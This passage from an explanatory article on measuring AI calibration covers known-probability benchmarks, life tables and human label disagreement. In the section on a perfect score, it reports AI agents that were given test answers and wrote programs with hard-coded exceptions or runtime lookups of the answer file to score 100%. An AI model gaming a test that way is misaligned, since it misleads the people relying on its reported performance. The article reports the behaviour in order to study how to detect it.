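Only ERT separated the two cases. Clustering used all eight variables, so most clusters mixed well-covered inputs with poorly covered ones. The worst-slice check searches many slices and reports the lowest coverage, so it shows an apparent failure even where there is none. An evaluator can reduce this bias by finding the slice in one half of the data and measuring its coverage in the other. Sorting by interval width would not have helped, because the intervals with uneven coverage all had the same width.

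An ERT near zero is weaker evidence than a high one. The classifier may have missed a pattern, so on average the estimate is at most the true value. The classifier also can't find a group that the recorded inputs don't identify, or one with only a few test cases.

ERT is also an average. In the 92% and 52% example, a perfect classifier would give 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 3.8 percentage points. Coverage of 93.8% for half the patients and 86.2% for the other half would also give 3.8, although no patient would be served nearly as badly. Squaring the distances from the 90% target before averaging distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.0076 for the first and 0.0014 for the second, but this version needs more data.

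Giving every group equal weight can also mislead, because a group with very few cases can distort the average. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) presents a method that finds groups automatically and is meant to even out their coverage. One of the paper's checks groups prediction sets by size. A few sets were empty, and because an empty set never contains the right answer, they formed a group 90 points below target and raised the average gap to nearly 50 points. In tests on numerical predictions, the method reduced the gap between interval widths by 44% but ERT by only 15%, so the apparent improvement depends heavily on which check is used.

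The classifier is perhaps most useful for finding groups of patients for whom coverage may be low. It estimates coverage for each patient, so the evaluator can look for traits shared by those with the lowest estimates. She can then define a group by those traits and measure its coverage on new patients.

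## What do benchmarks with known probabilities reveal?

On real data, an evaluator sees outcomes but not the true probabilities behind them, so every check so far has had to pool different cases. Researchers can avoid this by building an artificial world and calculating the probabilities from its rules, or by asking about large populations for which statisticians have already counted the frequencies. Both methods let them compare each reported probability with the true one for that input.

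### A company with a hidden cash buffer

Dai and colleagues released ProbabilityBench in October 2026, with three artificial worlds. In one, a committee accepts or rejects research papers. In another, companies repay their debts or default. In the third, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter through a file name. A program creates each case in four steps:

1. It draws all the facts of the case at random, with known probabilities.
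2. It applies a fixed rule to those facts to decide the outcome.
3. It removes some of the facts.
4. It turns the remaining facts into a short memo.

Chance enters only in the first step, so anyone who knew all the facts of a case would know its outcome. But the model reads only the memo, and many different cases can produce the same memo. To find the true probability of default for a memo, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the cases that produce it and calculate what share of that total comes from cases that end in default.

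In the credit world, a company's *margin* is its cash generation, cash buffer and access to refinancing, minus its debt payments and the loans falling due. The program adds a random adjustment that no memo includes to the margin. The adjustment is −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3, with probabilities of 3%, 9%, 76%, 9% and 3%. The company defaults if the total is below zero.

Take a company in a growing economy that generates 5 units of cash and has no access to refinancing. It owes 1 unit in regular debt payments and 6 in loans falling due. Its margin depends on its cash buffer:

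| Cash buffer | Margin | Adjustments that lead to default | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3, −1 or 0 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 3% |

(With a margin of 1, an adjustment of −1 leaves exactly zero, which is enough to pay.) Now suppose the memo omits the buffer and the two sizes are equally likely. The true probability of default given the memo is then the average of 88% and 3%, or 45.5%. A model that reports 88% might be right for the company's actual buffer, but its estimate would still be wrong given the memo, which offers no reason to prefer one buffer size to the other.

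The actual benchmark also has a third buffer size, 5, and this company would never default with it. The three sizes have probabilities of 48%, 27% and 25%, so the exact probability of default is 0.48 × 88% + 0.27 × 3% + 0.25 × 0%, or about 43%.

### How hard each world is

Known probabilities also give the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach from the memos. If the chance of default is 43%, the best guess is "no default", which is wrong 43% of the time. Averaging this unavoidable error over all possible memos gives the Bayes error for the whole world. Dai and colleagues control it by hiding more or less information:

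| World | Least hidden | More hidden | Most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Leaked letter | 1.9% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

In the credit world, hiding the cash buffer raises the Bayes error from 2.6% to 10.8%, and hiding the loans falling due raises it to 16.7%. The researchers can also make the random adjustment larger or more frequent. Doubling the probability of every nonzero adjustment would raise the 2.6% error to 5.2% without changing the memos.

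The leak world works differently. Each file name contains 16 random letters, and half of the workers replace one of them with the secret letter. The type of report determines which position they use, but the memo doesn't explain this rule. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to m letters, and the letter in the relevant position is one of them. A worker who leaked the secret always produces such a match, while an innocent one produces it by chance with probability m/26. The chance of a leak is therefore

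1 / (1 + m/26) = 26 / (26 + m).

The chance is 96% if the memo gives the exact letter, 76% if it gives a range of eight, and zero if there is no match.

### Turning the facts into text

Careless wording in the text that language models read could change the probabilities. For example, if the memos about companies with small hidden buffers were gloomier, a reader could infer the buffer's size from the tone. Dai and colleagues prove that the probabilities stay the same if the program writes each memo from the visible facts alone and a reader can recover every visible fact from the memo.

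Their program meets both conditions by using one fixed phrase for each fact, which makes the memos more uniform than real documents. Memos written by a language model would read more naturally, but their probabilities would be exact only if the researchers could show that the text still met both conditions.

Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of employees or the month of submission. The memo doesn't identify them as irrelevant, so the model has to infer which details matter. The researchers can give it example memos with their outcomes to learn from, but never the true probabilities.

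### Scoring a probability against the truth

Dai and colleagues score each report by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) from the truth. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, this is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The score is zero when the reported probability q equals the true probability p, and positive otherwise. For the memo with a true probability of 45.5%, a report of 50% scores 0.004, a report of 80% scores 0.29 and a report of 3% scores 0.92.

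KL divergence is the expected log loss of the model's reported probability minus the expected log loss of the true probability. An evaluator can't calculate the second term on real data, but she can calculate it exactly when the true probabilities are known. She also doesn't need to wait for outcomes, so the score doesn't depend on which companies happened to default.

The score becomes infinite if a model reports 0% for something that can happen. The researchers therefore treat any report below 0.1% as 0.1%, and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. This changed fewer than 3% of the reports in their main comparison. Nearly two thirds of the changed reports came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its score depends more than the others on where the researchers set these limits.

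### Sixteen models on the same memos

The comparison included eight generative models, which write text, and eight *decision models*. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision model as a system that takes a description of a situation and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, introduced this kind of interface. Software can act on the probabilities directly, for example by passing a case to a person when none is high enough.

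Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes and then assessed 900 new memos in each world. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both are generative models and cost far more than most of the decision models. Perplexity Decider was the cheapest model in every world, at $0.02 per million input tokens. Sonnet costs $2 per million input tokens plus $10 per million output tokens.

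Decision models were 10 of the 14 models on the *cost-quality frontier*. A model is on the frontier if no other model was both cheaper and closer to the truth. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the differences between neighbouring models are statistically significant. The comparison also left out some of the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A separate experiment varied the number of examples. In peer review, Jev's KL divergence fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap generative model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna's probabilities were further from the truth than if it had ignored the memos and given every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24%, which would score about 0.36.

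Dai and colleagues don't explain why. The examples show only whether each paper was accepted, which was partly luck, so Luna may have found patterns in chance outcomes. In the credit world, more examples helped both models. Luna's results also varied a lot between the three sets of test cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a developer can't assume that adding real cases to a prompt will improve the probabilities.

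Sharma and colleagues found a different failure in Jev using a simpler kind of known answer. Their benchmark includes customer-support tickets whose priority follows from a written rule that depends partly on the customer's service tier. When they removed the tier from the tickets, two priority levels fitted equally well. Jev still put an average of 89% probability on a single level, while three open models with the same kind of interface divided their probability between the two.

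But Jev was underconfident on every question in the benchmark's main calibration test. A developer who saw only that result might raise all of Jev's top probabilities, which would make its estimates for the ambiguous tickets worse.

### Checking the metrics themselves

When the true probabilities are known, researchers can score them as if they were a model's predictions, and the error should be zero if the metric is good. Dai and colleagues tested multicalibration error, a measure of miscalibration within many groups at once, in this way. They defined about 50 groups in each of two worlds, divided each group into ten bins by probability, and took the largest gap between probabilities and outcomes, weighted by the bin's share of all cases.

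Even the true probabilities had a positive error at every sample size tested. As with ECE, chance gaps in either direction count as error, and this metric reports the largest of hundreds of gaps. The error shrank as the sample grew, and the metric still distinguished a trained model from a forecaster who always gave the base rate. It is useful for comparing models, but a positive value doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated.

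Estimates of the Bayes error did worse. Developers would like to estimate it on real data, because it shows how much room for improvement a model has left. One classic method predicts each case's outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar other case, its *nearest neighbour*. With unlimited data, the error rate e of these predictions is at least the Bayes error and at most about twice as large. This gives a range for the Bayes error, from

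(1 − √(1 − 2e)) / 2

up to e itself. If the nearest neighbours are wrong 20% of the time, for instance, the range is 11% to 20%.

With limited data, even the nearest neighbour may be quite different, so its outcome is a poor guide and e comes out too high. Dai and colleagues tested this method and a related one using five neighbours. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially when the memos hid the least. Removing the irrelevant details helped but did not solve the problem.

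Such an estimate could lead a developer to stop improving a model too early. If the lowest achievable error rate is 2.6% but the estimated range starts at 11%, a model with an 11% error rate appears to be as good as possible, although most of its errors are avoidable. The models were often furthest from the attainable accuracy when the memos left out the least information.

### A perfect score that is worse than an honest one

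Dai and colleagues also asked an AI agent to write prediction programs. In one version, the agent saw 50 example memos with their outcomes. In the other, it also received the test cases with their answers, and the researchers told it to maximise accuracy on those cases.

Many of the programs written with access to the answers predicted all 500 test outcomes correctly. In the leak world with the least hidden information, one agent found the rule about positions and wrote a program that applied it to all but eleven memos. In those eleven, the secret letter had appeared in the right place by accident, and the agent had written exceptions for them.

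We can use the true probabilities to calculate how much those exceptions reduce accuracy. A file name with a matching letter has a 96.3% chance of containing a leak, so answering "no leak" has a 3.7% chance of being right. Each exception therefore reduces the expected number of correct answers by 0.926. Eleven of them reduce expected accuracy by 11 × 0.926 / 500, or 2 percentage points, from an attainable 98.2% to the program's 96.2%.

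An agent without the answers produced a program that found the same rule and applied it consistently. The program reached exactly the attainable accuracy, but it got only 97.8% of the recorded outcomes right because of accidental matches. An evaluator who looked only at recorded outcomes would have chosen the program with the exceptions.

Another program, in the credit world, looked up the answers in the test file as it ran. Deleting the file cut its accuracy from 100% to 84%. But deleting the file made no difference to the program with the eleven exceptions, so this check can't rule out that an agent has used the answers.

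A known Bayes error makes implausibly high scores easy to spot. When the credit memos hide the most information, no program can expect to get more than 83.3% of cases right, so one that gets all 500 right must have used the answers. On real data, the limit is unknown, so nobody can be sure that a high score is suspicious.

### Life expectancy as an answer key

Government *life tables* give the chance that a person of a certain age and sex will die in each future year. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses US tables to build a test called LifeEval. A typical question describes an American man who has reached age 25. The model predicts the age at which he will die, then estimates the probability that its prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

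To find the true probability, the researchers add up the chance of death at each age in the range. Suppose a woman of 90 has a 15% chance of dying at that age and, if she survives, a 17% chance of dying at 91. Her chance of dying at 90 or 91 is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17, or about 29%.

This target is slightly less exact than one from an artificial world, because the tables use death rates from 2022 alone and a man of 25 will live through many years with different rates.

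LifeEval was one of six question sets in a study of 11 models. The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their plan in advance, but they later changed how they scored LifeEval. Across the sets, the models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time.

LifeEval shows that some of this overconfidence arises because the models adjust their confidence too little when the allowed margin of error changes. When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by only 46.

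Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* defines it as people overestimating their performance on hard tasks and underestimating it on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) described the effect in language models before Michael and colleagues, who present its discovery in AI as new.

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, even without a bias towards self-flattery. A forecaster who reports 50% for every question and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated overall, but she looks overconfident on the questions that turned out to be hard and underconfident on those that turned out to be easy. Sorting questions by how many people or models got them wrong can therefore create the effect from ordinary uncertainty about difficulty.

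LifeEval avoids this problem because the difficulty is visible in the question. Guessing a lifespan to within one year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20, so the models could have lowered their confidence.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Five of the 11 models were *reasoning models*, which their developers had trained to work through a problem before answering. Michael and colleagues call the other six chat models. The two groups got very different results on LifeEval:

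| Measure | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence for each 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, had a 53.0% chance of being right on average but reported 79.8%. Its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question, defined as the chance that even the best possible guess would be wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, made about equally good guesses, with a 54.5% chance of being right, but reported 53.1%.

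Some of the models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another language model to check the answers for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers without such evidence, but this left fewer than 50 questions for each of these three reasoning models. The best evidence that reasoning models do better therefore comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed almost no sign of memorisation and was still well calibrated.

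The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups also differ in size and age. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. On their multiple-choice questions, its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting and about 0.12 at the standard and high settings. More reasoning improved the score up to a point, though it may have done so partly by improving the answers.

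### Other population statistics

Other population statistics besides life tables also provide known frequencies. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested models against ten sets of US statistics on subjects such as health, work and crime. It gives the example of a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has a body mass index of 29, and wants to know her chance of having diabetes. Overall, the models reproduced such frequencies poorly.

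For models whose internal probabilities aren't available, the researchers asked the same question many times and counted the answers. These counts may not reflect what a model has learned. If 30% of people in some group have tried a drug, a model that has learned this figure could still answer "no" every time, because "no" is the most likely answer.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for averages instead, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few people are likely to have published that figure, so a model has to estimate it from related knowledge. The model gives a range of plausible values with probabilities, and the researchers compare this with the figure they calculate from survey or company data.

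The quality of the estimates depended heavily on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from five randomly chosen cases on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the pay questions. Calibration and the ranking of models also changed with the subject. The targets contain some error because the researchers calculated them from limited samples. The error grows as the group becomes more specific, since fewer survey respondents match the description.

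### Have newer models fixed this?

The LifeEval study tested models from 2024 and 2025. Tests of models from 2026 mostly compare confidence with outcomes rather than with known probabilities, but they suggest that the best models have improved on some tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

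The same model did much worse on other tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on answering questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident in answers that were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the same test. The Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its success rate by 51 points on the open mathematical conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues used. The gap was largest on the hardest task, as the hard-easy effect predicts, but the three tests also differ in many other ways.

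Newer models aren't consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The strongest models often reported 25% confidence, the chance of a random guess among four options being right, but they were right considerably more often. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended. Researchers can't establish the true probability of a right answer by writing a question that seems unanswerable, but they can calculate it in an artificial world.

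### From an artificial world to a hospital

Good results in an artificial world don't show that a model's probabilities will be accurate on real patients. ProbabilityBench memos contain ready-made assessments, such as "weak cash generation", that a bank would have to work out from accounts that may be incomplete or misleading. The researchers also chose the outcome rule and all the probabilities, while a real disease may follow a rule nobody has thought to simulate. The examples and test cases come from the same artificial world, but a hospital's patients and equipment change.

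A good result on one task may not hold on even a slightly different one. Claude Sonnet 4 had an expected calibration error of 0.06 on LifeEval, but 0.45 on a set of prewritten answers, half of which were deliberately false. Its confidence across that whole set averaged 96%, but only 52% of the answers were right. In ProbabilityBench, additional examples improved Luna's probabilities in the credit world but worsened them in peer review. Conditions on a road or in a hospital differ from these tests far more than the tests differ from each other.

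A failure in an artificial world is more informative than a success. If a metric wrongly reports miscalibration when given the true probabilities, it can make the same mistake on real data, where nobody would notice. If a model is 89% sure of one answer when two fit equally well, it may also be too sure of a diagnosis when a scan fits two diseases. Such tests are also cheap. Sharma and colleagues spent about 5 dollars on their entire evaluation of Jev. Developers can therefore use artificial worlds to reject bad estimators early, but before relying on one that passes, they still need outcomes from the place where they intend to use it.

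## Can repeated human labels or answer frequencies stand in for the true uncertainty?

Artificial worlds supply exact probabilities only for artificial cases. For real pictures, sentences and scans, researchers can ask many people to label the same case and treat the shares of their answers as probabilities. If 70 of 100 people label a blurry picture a cat and 30 label it a dog, the reference is 70% cat and 30% dog. An evaluator can compare a model's probabilities with this reference directly, but whether that comparison is appropriate depends on what the model is meant to predict.

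### From many judgements to a distribution

The best-known collection of this kind for images is CIFAR-10H (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*). It contains 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs. About 51 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, such as cat, ship or truck. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, which is useful here because people rarely disagree about sharp ones. An obvious picture every 20 trials served as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 participants who got more than a quarter of these wrong.

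ChaosNLI does something similar for language. Annotators read a short context and a statement, then decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 such pairs, and for each of 1,532 examples of a related task. They chose pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The new labels overturned the old majority for 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% from the other. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neither".

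In medicine, experts often draw outlines instead of choosing labels. Four radiologists marked each chest CT scan in the LIDC-IDRI collection, so a researcher can give every pixel a probability equal to the share of radiologists who included it in a lump. With four radiologists, that share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Having thousands of pixels doesn't help much, because a radiologist who draws generous outlines includes the whole rim of the lump at once. The four opinions also aren't fully independent, since each radiologist saw the others' anonymous marks before finalizing their own.

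### How many labels it takes

If a share p of all possible annotators would choose an answer, the share among k independent annotators has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / k).

If the true share is 0.7, the standard error of the observed share is 0.14 with 10 labels, 0.06 with 51 and 0.05 with 100. Disagreement can also go unseen in a small panel. If 90% of people would choose an answer, there is a 35% chance that ten annotators will all choose it.

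Because of this noise, a model that reports exactly the true 70% will appear to be off by 11 percentage points on average when the reference comes from ten labels. Dai and colleagues warn that uncertainty in such references can obscure small differences between similar models.

With squared distances, an evaluator can correct for the noise by subtracting s(1 − s)/(k − 1) from each one, where s is the observed share and k is the number of labels per case. The debiased calibration estimator makes a similar correction. Absolute distances can reward a model for reporting the wrong share. If the true share is 80% and each case has three labels, all three annotators choose the popular answer 51% of the time, so a model gets the smallest average distance by reporting 100%.

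### What a 70/30 split can mean

A split vote may mean that the case is ambiguous. For example, a picture may be too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, so anyone who looked at it twice might give two different answers.

Disagreement between labels may also come from the annotators. If one in ten annotators clicks at random among ten categories, even a clear picture of a cat will be labelled "cat" only 91% of the time on average. Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use it to spot careless work. Instead, they tested people on examples where more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed. About 40% of candidates for the statement task failed an entry test of five easy examples. Later, a tenth of the examples were hidden checks, and anyone who scored below 75% on them had to stop. Accuracy on the checks still levelled off at around 92%, so some of the disagreement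 in the dataset is probably due to slips. These tests also don't remove differences in training. Two radiologists from different hospitals can both pass every easy case and still habitually draw a tumour's edge in different places.

Or people may hold different views. One ChaosNLI item pairs a context describing an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom with the statement that she is sewing. The labels split 35, 31 and 34, perhaps because people differ over what counts as sewing. Each annotator could be quite sure of their answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that votes may come from several subpopulations, in which case the overall shares describe none of them.

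The counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations for the disagreement. Asking the same people again would help, because someone guessing at a blurry image will often change their answer, while someone with a settled view won't. Recording who gave each label would also help, because if the labels differ mainly by hospital, the disagreement is more likely to come from convention than from the scan.

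Votes can understate doubt as well. Under ChaosNLI's instructions, unsure annotators pick the best category. For example, if every annotator thinks a picture is 60% likely to show a cat, they all vote for cat, and the reference probability becomes 100%.

### Agreement among doctors and the chance of disease

The share of radiologists who call a lump cancer estimates what the next radiologist will say, but it may not match the chance that the patient has cancer. Suppose ten radiologists all call a smooth lump benign, but biopsies show that 5% of such lumps are cancer. The same radiologists might split five to five on another lump, although biopsies find cancer in only a fifth of lumps like it. To check whether vote shares are calibrated to the risk of disease, an evaluator has to collect cases where, say, 30% of readers suspected cancer and count how many of those patients had it.

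*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and argues that where experts persistently disagree, their distribution of labels is itself the ground truth, not a noisy measurement of something else. This is plausible when the question is whether a statement follows from a sentence, because the right answer depends almost entirely on how competent readers understand the words. It is much less plausible when the question is whether a tumour is malignant, because the answer doesn't depend on what the experts think.

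Peterson and colleagues claim more modestly that, for photographs, human labels are the best available estimate of p(y|x). They trained eight kinds of network on the share of people who chose each label and compared them with networks trained on single labels. Training on the shares raised accuracy on other photographs from the same collection from 83.5% to 84.5% and made the networks far less confident when they were wrong. The shares clearly contain useful information that a single label leaves out, but these results don't show that they are the true probabilities.

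### Calibration against a majority vote

Most datasets keep only the most common label. If annotators split 70/30 on every case, a model that reports 70% for the popular answer matches that label every time. Its accuracy is therefore 100% and its ECE is 0.30, while a model that reports 100% has an ECE of 0.

Baan and colleagues found the same problem in ChaosNLI. They tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, before and after temperature scaling, and compared it with an imaginary predictor that copies the human shares exactly:

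| Predictor | ECE against the majority label | Average distance from the human shares |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact copy of the human shares | 0.25 | 0 |

The perfect copy has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the model's ECE but barely moved its predictions towards the human shares. It reduced the largest errors but worsened the match in cases that had matched well before. Temperature scaling also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers chose the scaling constant using the test data itself.

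Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each example and treated those shares as a prediction, to see how small a distance one could realistically hope for. These shares were far closer to the full set of votes than the predictions of either version of RoBERTa were. They conclude that evaluators should compare models with the human shares on each example, and stop measuring calibration against the majority vote where people inherently disagree.

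The majority label can be exactly what a user cares about. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes two readings of a model's probability, as the chance that its answer is right or as the spread of human answers. If a company will mark the model's answers against a fixed key made by majority vote, a model that assigns 70% to its answers and is marked right every time is underconfident. The ECE of 0.25 is correct for that purpose, but it doesn't measure whether the model has captured the disagreement among people.

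*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) suggests measuring calibration against one randomly chosen annotator's label per case instead of the majority vote, so each case needs only one label. In the 70/30 example, the model that reports 70% then matches the label about 70% of the time and is correctly judged to be calibrated. In the paper's benchmarks, recalibrating with one random label per case worked as well as using the full label distribution, while recalibrating with majority votes left models too confident, especially where annotators disagreed most. For this purpose, a dataset with one randomly chosen annotator per case can therefore be better than one that records only the majority vote of five.

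### What a second opinion adds

One random label per case is enough to check an average, but it can't show which cases are ambiguous. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* with X-rays of bones that may need a cast. Suppose a model reports a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each X-ray in a large group. Every X-ray might be ambiguous, or half the bones might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's label per X-ray, the evaluator sees half yes and half no either way.

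Having a second doctor label the same X-rays independently shows whether the X-rays are ambiguous or clear. The two doctors will disagree on about half of the X-rays if each one is so ambiguous that either label is equally likely, and on none if every X-ray is clear.

A second label also makes it possible to measure a model's average squared distance from the true probability p. This distance is the model's Brier score minus the average of p(1 − p), which is unknown with only one label per case. Two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates that average. A model that always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. For the ambiguous X-rays, the average of p(1 − p) is also 0.25, so the model's error is zero. For the clear ones, the average is zero, so the error is 0.25 and each reported probability is off by 50 percentage points.

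*Higher-order calibration* extends this idea to models that report a second-order distribution. Among all cases that get the same report, the true probabilities must be distributed as the report describes. The right report puts all its weight at 50% for the ambiguous X-rays, and half at 0% and half at 100% for the clear ones.

An evaluator can't observe the true probabilities, so she checks a weaker condition using k labels per case. She calculates the share of positive labels for each case, called a *k-snapshot*, and compares the spread of these shares with the spread the model predicts. Ahdritz and colleagues proved that the weaker condition approaches the full one at a rate of 1/√k, so halving the remaining gap may take four times as many labels. The method can validate predictions of what doctors will say about an X-ray, but not predictions of whether the patient will be alive in five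 years, because that outcome happens only once.

### A good fit to two labels

Dai and colleagues used the known probabilities in ProbabilityBench to measure how much it matters that each case has few labels. They trained a simple model on 1,000 cases and sorted new cases into ten groups by the model's predicted probability. Then they drew between 1 and 50 labels for each of 2,000 cases and used the observed spread of label shares in each group as the prediction for that group.

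In the credit world with the most information hidden, two labels per case gave an apparently excellent result. The predicted spread was only 0.017 away from the spread of shares that two labels should produce. But it was 0.144 away from the spread of the true probabilities. (The distance is the average amount by which the predicted probabilities would have to move to match the target, so this is an error of about 14 percentage points.)

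In the paper's simple example, every case in a group has a true probability of 50%. With two labels per case, a quarter of the cases get a label share of 0%, half get 50% and a quarter get 100%. A model that predicts this pattern fits the labels perfectly, but it implies that half the cases are certain when none is. Its error about the true probabilities is 0.25. In the credit world, the two targets were 0.145 apart, which accounts for nearly all the error. The gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

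Two labels can still be useful, and Dai and colleagues note that the gap isn't a lower limit for every method. In the example, half of the pairs disagree, which can happen only if every probability is exactly 50%. An evaluator who allows for sampling noise, instead of reading the raw shares as probabilities, would therefore get the right answer from the same labels. Real panels have a further problem because doctors who trained together may make the same mistakes, whereas the experiment's labels are independent by construction.

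### Questions with several right answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tried to get reference probabilities for factual questions without human labels, by counting how often English Wikipedia states each possible answer. They searched for passages that contain both an answer and the question's key words, then used a language model to check that each passage states the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives 35%, 36% and 29%. They did this for 468 questions in the MAQA\* dataset and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*. Counts from other large text collections gave similar shares.

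They then measured each model's error as the KL divergence of its answer probabilities from these shares, and asked whether uncertainty estimators could tell which questions had the larger errors. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters:

| Estimator | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
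| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The most ambiguous questions were worse still, and many estimators ranked them in the wrong order. The reason is fairly simple. If a question has one right answer, a model that spreads its probability over several must be giving too little to the right one. If a question has several right answers, the spread may be correct. Suppose a model gives two answers 50% each. Its error is zero if the reference is also 50/50, and 0.69 if only one answer is right, but its output is the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues proved that no formula applied to the output alone can separate such cases. (Whether other information can do so is a question about epistemic uncertainty in general.)

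The proof is more convincing than the reference probabilities. Wikipedia mentions Elsa about twice as often as Anna, so the reference for "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. Both answers are right, so a model that always says "Anna" makes no factual mistake, yet it gets a huge error on this benchmark. Similarly, how often an encyclopedia mentions a diabetes drug isn't the chance that the drug suits a particular patient. Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that a model's answers tend to follow the frequencies in its training text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models converge to these shares with unlimited data. The near-chance scores therefore show that estimators can't detect departures from text frequencies, but the estimators may still detect wrong answers.

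### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Goloburda and colleagues tested that more directly by accepting any valid answer as correct. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer without asking what the user meant. Averaged over five models, the prediction-rejection ratio for how much the answers varied in meaning fell from 0.59 with one right answer to 0.43 with several, which is still well above chance. The ratio for stated confidence fell most, from 0.61 to 0.26.

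The versions also call for different actions. A model that lacks the knowledge should look up the answer or abstain. If it has several valid answers, it can give any of them, and if the question is vague, it should ask for clarification. A single uncertainty score doesn't show which action is right, and Goloburda and colleagues found that the estimators fail in opposite ways in the last two cases. Varied samples can make a model look unsure when every answer is right, while a vague question can get a confident reply.

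Estimating whether a question is ambiguous can help a system interpret its uncertainty scores. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for the rest, and weighted them by the estimated chance that a question was ambiguous. This improved error prediction, raising the prediction-rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some uncertainty scores. It helped even on TriviaQA, which Tomov and colleagues had used as their unambiguous comparison but in which about 16% of questions are ambiguous.

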